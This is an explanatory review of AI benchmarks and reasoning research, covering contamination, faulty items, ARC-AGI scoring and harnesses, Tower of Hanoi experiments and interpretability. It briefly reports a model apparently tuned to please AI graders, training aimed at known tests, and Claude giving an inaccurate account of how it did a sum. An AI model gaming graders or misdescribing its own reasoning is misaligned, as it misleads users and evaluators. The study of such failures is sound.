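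**Contamination.** If a test's questions or answers are in the training data, a model can score well by remembering them. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. FrontierMath came under the same suspicion because OpenAI paid for its development and had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4, and to their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern. On the easier tiers, where OpenAI had all the problems but only some of the solutions, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

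A model can also solve a problem in a way that the problem's author did not foresee. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Using the literature well is a skill, but the problem was meant to test a different one.

Some benchmark questions are faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update addressed errors in 42% of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports. Submitted questions went to reviewers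 only if models appeared to fail them, which probably contributed to the errors. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the filter. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong official answers, and models seldom gave the same wrong answers, nearly all of those 3,500 questions would pass and would make up about 27% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers.

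OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct repairs. Those roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer who had never seen the tests might therefore score only about 84%, and a much higher score could mean that a model had learned what particular tests required. In 2026, OpenAI also found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

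Most such faults make models look worse than they are. When researchers corrected Humanity's Last Exam, the scores of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. These faults are a reason to distrust small differences between models and comparisons between test versions, but they do not explain why scores have risen so much over time.

**Training aimed at known tests.** A company can improve a score without using any of a test's questions by training its model on many similar ones. Chollet's objection that developers can buy skill applies here, because such training may do little for other kinds of task. Outsiders rarely know what a company trained on, so they have to look for signs such as a high score that does not match users' experience. The blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November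 2026, as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will favour, and reports mostly negative feedback from users. This is one commentator's reading of informal reports, and it cannot establish how OpenAI trained the model.

**Coverage.** Even a clean and accurate benchmark gives no direct evidence about work it leaves out. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with a US government list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. A language model matched each benchmark prompt to the tasks it resembled. Only 924 tasks, about 5%, had at least five matching prompts, and they came from only 208 occupations. Benchmarks covered much of what lawyers do but hardly any of what legal secretaries or court clerks do. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours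 on tasks with little or no coverage.

Mercor sells tests of this kind, so it gains if people believe that more are needed. Its method also makes coverage look thinner than it is, because it excluded tests that models already do well on, limited the number of benchmarks for each group of jobs and left out question-and-answer tests. Many of the uncovered tasks are physical, and most definitions of AGI do not require physical work. Still, the map includes plenty of office work that few benchmarks test. Success on the tasks that researchers chose is weak evidence that models would succeed at this work, though the lack of tests does not show that they would fail.

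### Gains on new and private tests

Those who take the rising scores seriously can reply that models also improve rapidly on questions they cannot have seen, and results on FrontierMath support them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems over two runs. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved ten, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55%, or eleven. GPT-6 Astra failed only one of the 41 private problems in the corrected set, so it must have solved nearly all of those that OpenAI did not hold. OpenAI's access to the other problems cannot explain that result.

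OpenAI's tests of computer attacks also show rapid progress, but at a much lower level. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because the models might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from flaws no more than three months old. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the tasks were harder, not because the models could no longer rely on memory, but Astra still had a large lead over Sol.

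*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still unsolved in August 2026, which rules out leaked solutions. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). This low score doesn't show that the model falls short of people, since no mathematician had solved any of the 68.

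These results make memorised answers a poor explanation for the recent gains. They answer the objection about coverage much less well, because a new test usually contains the same sort of task as the old one, with a complete written description and a gradable result. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) is one of the broader new tests, covering eleven fields that include law, chip design and biology. The best model scored 12% when the test came out in early November. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and insurance. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering.

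A low score on a new test is not strong evidence against the models either. Test makers look for tasks that current models fail, and they replace a test once models do well on it. Artificial Analysis, for example, now lists Humanity's Last Exam among its legacy tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Researchers could keep finding hard questions of this kind even after a system matched people at most cognitive work. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* also says that high accuracy on the exam would show expert performance on closed questions, but would not by itself suggest AGI or an ability to do research independently.

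## Tests of learning unfamiliar tasks: ARC-AGI

Most benchmarks measure skills that a model already has. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns a task it has never seen. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argues for this approach using the example of chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would also help them learn many other things. A chess program may instead get its skill from its programmers' knowledge or from training on more games than a person could play in a lifetime, and be unable to learn anything else.

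Chollet concludes that skill at a task is evidence of intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. Such a test has to control for what the test-taker already knows and how much it has practised. ARC-AGI puzzles therefore use no words and rely only on "core knowledge" that nearly everyone has, such as simple geometry and the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are private, which limits practice.

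### Three generations of puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid is three cells wide and the second is nine. Wherever the small grid has a coloured cell, the large one has a copy of the whole small pattern, and the rest is blank. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the average puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests.

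ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles require more steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes each. In one puzzle, part of the grid is a key containing coloured shapes with different numbers of holes. The solver must notice that the number of holes determines a shape's colour, then recolour the other shapes to match.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and takes one action at a time, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In the game ls20, the player moves a block through a maze and has to discover that one tile changes a symbol at the edge of the screen, that the exit opens only when this symbol matches the exit's symbol, and that each move uses energy. Later levels combine rules from earlier levels.

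The foundation tried to stop players from winning by luck or by reusing a solution from another game. Its target was for random key presses to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but they win the first level of ls20 about once in 355. The designers also compared games by program length, a measure that Chollet's definition of intelligence uses. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

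### Human baselines and scoring

Two people scored 97% and 98% on private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). These scores are well above the human average of 64% that Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) cite for a somewhat easier public set in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. For ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation tested over 400 untrained people and kept only puzzles that people could solve.

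For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation paid over 450 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. It bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, so the statement does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. The results table in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 342 attempts at the 25 public games. Players finished the whole game in 145 of those attempts, or 42%.

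The scoring rule compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions by the model)².

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of people completed it. If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, it scores (20/40)², or 25%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise trial and error more heavily. To save money, it stops a model that reaches five times the baseline, where the score for the level would be 4%. A model can earn a small bonus on levels where it beats the baseline. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the model finished. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model loses no points for thinking longer.

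A model that won every game with twice as many actions as the baseline would therefore score 25%. A score of about 63% could mean that a model finished every game with 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched the baseline on some levels and failed the others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

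### Scores since 2020

The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, scored 76% in one test and 88% in a second. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the second test used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, so the format was not new to the model.

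Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The best original score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In April 2026 the foundation changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median player, and Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead with 0.50%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that the record then rose to 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 and to 7.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Opus 5 scored 30.2% the same month.

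GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and summarises long histories, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much reasoning the model does before acting.

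| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

On the Standard harness, the whole test was cheaper when Astra reasoned more, because it needed fewer moves. The semi-private set, which the foundation uses for models that run on a company's own servers, has 55 games. If each run covered every game once, the best result cost about $340 per game. Human testers received about $130 for a session averaging nine games, plus $5 for each win, or less than $20 per game. Astra was much more expensive, but it used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%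 on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, traces these two action figures to the maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, so they do not describe how Astra played on the Standard harness.

### The effect of the harness

OpenAI had complained in July about how the foundation tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, retained reasoning, which lets the model read its earlier thoughts, and compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced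 a sixth as much text.

The foundation uses a plain harness because it wants to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who built the software around it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers at Duke University wrote after studying a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. High scores on the public games can be even weaker evidence of a model's ability, since the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying recordings of human players.

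The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore compares Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, and criticises the many reports, including TNW's own, that compare 99.9% with 7.8%. The improvement under the Standard harness is still eightfold in about two months. No similar comparison is available for the two newer settings, because Sol's 38.3% was on the public games, which are easier.

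The same interface may still not suit every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, but the Standard harness leaves them only notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter supplies memory but, unlike the Duke harness, no strategies for the games. According to TNW, any developer can use the features behind it. Burnell and colleagues' argument for testing whole systems applies here, since customers use a model together with its memory. Chollet accepts general settings of this kind. He told The Decoder that different settings create "a potential parity issue" but are acceptable if companies clearly report the settings and the cost.

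The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with other models, but the 99.9% score is more relevant to whether today's technology can learn these games, because people also remember their recent thoughts. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That run should have produced little reasoning to retain, so Astra's memory of the game itself probably explains much of the improvement.

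Other models may also do far better with more software around them. TNW reports that with a harness from Nvidia, Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for its own harness with the same model, but it ran that test itself, and a result on the public games would be weak evidence for the reasons above.

### Intended and unintended rules

A model can produce a correct grid without finding the rule the puzzle's author intended. Beger, Mitchell and their co-authors tested for this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to give both the answer and the rule in words. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted all the examples, or wrong.

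In one puzzle, the solver should output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead listed the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by code number and took the second smallest, which gave the right answer. In another, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size and then by colour code, and removed the first two. This fitted the examples but failed on the test grid.

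When o3 received the grids as numbers, it solved up to 77.1% of the tasks, compared with 73% for people. But Beger and colleagues found that even the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did, so accuracy alone overstated the models' ability to abstract. When the models received pictures instead, accuracy fell sharply, to 5.6% for o3 at medium effort without tools. Many of the models' rules were still the intended ones, so here accuracy understated their ability to abstract.

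The comparison with people is not quite even. People saw the puzzles as pictures, so they could not sort colours by code number. The study also had descriptions of people's rules only for the puzzles those people solved. A model might not have used its stated rule to find the answer, although the rules matched the answers in over 90% of the cases checked. The three models date from 2025 and newer ones have far outperformed them, so the results cannot establish how Astra solves a game, but they are a good reason to check more than the final score.

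Testing the same rule many times can show whether a model has fully grasped it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the open-weight models it tested, which anyone can download, solved 63.5% of the grids, but no model solved all ten grids in more than 24% of the puzzles. If models either grasped a rule completely or missed it completely, these two figures would be about the same. The gap suggests that the models often found a rule that worked on only some grids, or made mistakes in applying it. They did worst on counting and ordering. The models were fairly small, and the study did not include the systems at the top of the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

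### Practice on similar puzzles

Private puzzles prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a company can still train it on puzzles of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how. The company has a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions with a program, then trains it on the reasoning that worked. Repeated millions of times, this could cover so many possible rules that few test puzzles would be new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not companies intended it. When it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a grid of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the ARC colour code. ARC material was evidently in the model's training data, but this does not show how much that material raised its score.

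The foundation published only 25 ARC-AGI-3 games and made the private ones harder and deliberately different, but the format has been public since 2025. The Decoder points out that Anthropic could have paid people to label useful moves and mistakes in similar games before releasing Opus 5, which would fit Chollet's claim that labellers repair models' known failures. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic did this.

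Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, provides an indirect test. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Its output described the hidden rules of one conventional game before its first move, yet it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of this type. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad result might be a quirk, since Opus 4.8 also did better than Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Two games are too few to choose between these explanations.

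The same doubt applies to Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that enough practice could remove the need to adapt during the test, and Astra's score of 96.7% with no reasoning effort is roughly what one would expect if that had happened. But Astra may still have adapted during the test, because a model can learn from the moves in its input without writing out any reasoning. Finding out which explanation is right would require a record of Astra's training, or games in a format that did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

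### Near-saturation and AGI

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Before Astra, it cited the gap between people and models on these games as proof that AGI had not arrived. After Astra nearly closed the gap, Kamradt wrote that the foundation had said from the start that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The two positions are consistent, because the ability to learn simple games is necessary for AGI but may not be sufficient.

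The games also cover only a small part of what people learn. They are closed worlds with fixed rules, where the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A successful human attempt typically took eight minutes, whereas learning a trade takes years and involves other people, unclear feedback and changing goals. Each game also ends too soon to test whether the player would remember it a month later, so it does not measure lasting learning after training.

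Even so, Astra's result is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat what they have been taught. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that models' reasoning was tied to knowledge from training and that highly efficient adaptation was still far off. Five months later, Astra learned most of the private games in fewer moves than the median tester. Under a definition of AGI based on performance, that closes a gap that had looked very large. Under Chollet's definition, the size of the advance depends on how much the model was trained on similar games, which the score does not measure.

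## Controlled experiments on reasoning

A correct answer does not show whether a model reasoned its way to it or recognised a familiar pattern. To tell these apart, researchers change a detail of the task that should not affect the reasoning required, then measure how far accuracy falls. For example, a pupil who has only memorised the answer to dividing 84 apples among 7 children will not be able to divide 96 pears among 6. A fall in accuracy suggests that the model relied on the detail that changed. But some changes also make the task harder, which would lower the accuracy of even a model that reasons well. Most disputes about these experiments are over whether the change made the task harder.

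### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks on which models did well. In one, the model had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 46 plus 25 is 72, not 71. The method is otherwise the same as in ordinary addition. When it wrote out its steps, GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, got 98.2% of sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9.

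Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 easier questions about each changed rule, to check whether it had understood the instruction. It was right 90% of the time when asked which number comes next in base 9. The chess task was to judge whether a four-move opening was legal, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored 87.8% with the usual setup and 53.6% with the knights and bishops swapped. It named the new starting squares correctly every time, so it had understood the new rule but could hardly use it to judge openings.

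Familiarity explains part of the pattern. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9, which is closer to base 10 but rarer. However, its base-9 score rose to 88.4% after 16 worked examples, and models did better than chance on most of the changed tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models both reason and recite. They suspect that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time, but did not measure this.

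### Reworded school mathematics

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling each template 50 times produced 50 versions of the same test. The paper also introduced harder versions with extra conditions, and a set called GSM-NoOp, in which each question includes a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one of these questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

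| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (small open model) | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview (early reasoning model) | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The effect of new names and numbers is the weakest of these results. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 90% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small drop may be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that 21 of the 25 models they tested did better on the original questions than on a typical new version, which could be a sign of contamination. But they concede that the drops are not significant under a statistical test that other researchers consider more suitable.

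The extra conditions add real work, so a drop there does not separate reasoning from pattern-matching. In any case, o1-preview barely lost any accuracy.

The drop in accuracy when irrelevant clauses are added is far too large to be due to chance. Most models did not recover even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and do not reason formally. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the models tend to turn every number into an operation. Pupils may do the same, since school problems seldom contain irrelevant numbers, but the study did not include a human comparison group.

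### The Tower of Hanoi

Several of the same researchers, most of them at Apple, then made puzzles longer instead of rewording them. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles, of which the Tower of Hanoi became the best known. It has three pegs, with a stack of discs of different sizes on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

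To move n discs, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives

minimum number of moves = 2ⁿ − 1.

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three discs, 1,023 with 10 and 32,767 with 15. The method stays the same, so a larger puzzle mainly tests whether the model can keep applying it without a mistake.

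Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models had to list every move without running code, and a single illegal move meant failure.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as or better than the reasoning models, and wrote much less. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and failed at nine.

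Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how reasoning models use extra computation. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. The method for the Tower of Hanoi was a complete set of instructions, but the one for a second puzzle, Checker Jumping, was to try moves and backtrack when they failed. The model still had to search in that puzzle, so its failure there is weaker evidence that it could not follow instructions.

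Solution length alone did not predict failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make over 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it typically made a mistake by about the fourth move of a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has fewer examples of River Crossing.

### Objections and replies

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. At about 10 tokens per move, a 15-disc solution takes roughly 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. Shojaee and colleagues later removed all sizes above 12 discs. But an eight-disc solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain the collapse at that size. Lawsen accepts this and argues that models cut their lists short by choice, citing one that wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll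 stop here". Such a choice could explain an unfinished list but not a wrong move, and with eight discs, models typically made their first wrong move around the 40th of 255.

His second objection was right. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the original experiment counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them, and noted that models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested only solvable versions and found that models could handle more than 100 pairs. But the number of pairs is a poor measure of this puzzle's difficulty. If the boat holds four, two pairs can cross and one can return, over and over, without anyone leaving their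 partner.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. A correct program is evidence of what a whole system can do, which Burnell and colleagues recommend assessing, but it does not show whether the model can carry out a long procedure itself. Neither paper tested whether people could list 1,023 moves without a mistake.

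A sudden collapse may also come from small errors that build up over many moves. DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% at eight discs is about what a 99.3% chance of getting each of the 255 moves right would produce. At that rate, a nine-disc solution of 511 moves would succeed only about 3% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested an explanation of this kind by asking models for the first moves of a 10-disc puzzle, with the disc labels shuffled so that memorised solutions would not work. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a formula based on the accumulation of small random errors.

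Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, and its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out random token choice as the cause, but not errors in how the model computes the probabilities. A constant error rate cannot fully explain the collapse. If one move in 40 is wrong at eight discs, the same rate would ruin more than half of all five-disc solutions, which take 31 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of those. Errors must become more frequent as the puzzle grows, perhaps because the position is harder to track.

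Models still failed on larger puzzles when they could give shorter answers. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* had a model solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and it still struggled at around eight discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) let models make each move with a tool and see the resulting position, but this did not delay the collapse in performance as the puzzles grew.

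*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided the work more finely and solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, it called a model several times with only the information needed for that step, and chose the answer by vote. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the result is evidence that a well-designed system can execute a plan reliably, but it does not show that the model could have planned the work.

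### What models represent internally

In the experiments above, researchers infer reasoning from a model's output. Other researchers examine the numbers a network computes while producing its answer. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time.

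They then trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to work out the position on the board from Othello-GPT's internal numbers. The probe was wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter when it used an untrained copy of the model. A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal numbers to change the colour of a disc. Othello-GPT's moves changed to suit the altered board, so next-token prediction had produced a representation of the game that the model used to choose its moves.

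In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues found a case where accurate prediction did not lead to the underlying law. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. Then they trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

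F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The model predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they found nonsensical ones that differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

This transformer did not need forces to predict orbits, so its failure is weak evidence about models trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro examples of forces and asked them to predict others. Their predictions did not follow Newton's law either, although all three models can state it. In a similar test with Othello, a model often reconstructed a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the real one. This suggests a limit to Li and colleagues' result, since a network may represent only as much of the world as its predictions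 require.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces reasoning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. The researchers identified internal patterns that correspond to concepts and followed how one pattern activates another. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a pattern for Texas and then one for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer became Sacramento. The model had therefore used an intermediate step that did not appear in its output, rather than simply recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

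The same work gives a reason to distrust a model's account of its own reasoning. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of its network estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as a school textbook would. The researchers say their tracing gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

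### Which failures remain in 2026

Models have become better at reasoning without writing out the steps, as in the Dallas example. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported in January 2026 that recent models could link two or three facts without a chain of thought. In June, *Think Fast* (2026) estimated the length of the tasks that leading models can complete without one, measured by the time people need for them. These tests measure behaviour and do not show how the models reason. The proved limits on a single pass still apply to chains of facts of unlimited length.

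Systems that can write a program or divide the work well can now solve long puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the design to nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and reports that later models without such help, such as GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2, still show a sharp collapse. Those models date from 2025, and their successors may fail only at larger puzzle sizes.

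*LEAD* (2026) investigates why long solutions fail even when the prompt contains the best strategy. It distinguishes between choosing the wrong move and choosing the right move but miscalculating the new position. It also compares solutions written in one long context with solutions that use a fresh call for each move, given only the current position. Earlier reasoning cannot mislead the model in a fresh call, but the model also has no record of earlier moves to check for mistakes.

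Sensitivity to small changes has not disappeared either. In the closest 2026 evidence, Kelly and colleagues found that scores dropped when models had to be right across repeated attempts and related versions of a simple question. Most of the errors involved images, however, so the result does not show how 2026 models would do on the base-9 sums or the kiwi problem. Until those tests are rerun on 2026 models, the two failures are evidence only about the models of 2023 and 2024. Similarly, the failure to apply Newton's law is evidence only about the 2025 models tested.

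The remaining failure on long procedures matters most for work that a program can't do and that hasn't been divided into checkable steps. An office worker or a model can use a spreadsheet for a thousand identical calculations, but not for a long negotiation, where an early mistake may go unnoticed and affect everything that follows.

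## Comparisons with human abilities, including memory and learning

Besides reasoning, most definitions of AGI require a system to see, remember and learn roughly as well as people do. Puzzles and mathematics problems barely test these other abilities. Psychologists have been classifying human abilities and writing tests for each for more than a century, and researchers have begun to apply their methods to language models. The clearest weakness they have found is in memory, because a model's weights do not store anything it encounters after training.

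### A score modelled on intelligence tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists later developed factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that could produce such correlations. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarises decades of this work by sorting abilities into three levels, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling a list of words, at the bottom.

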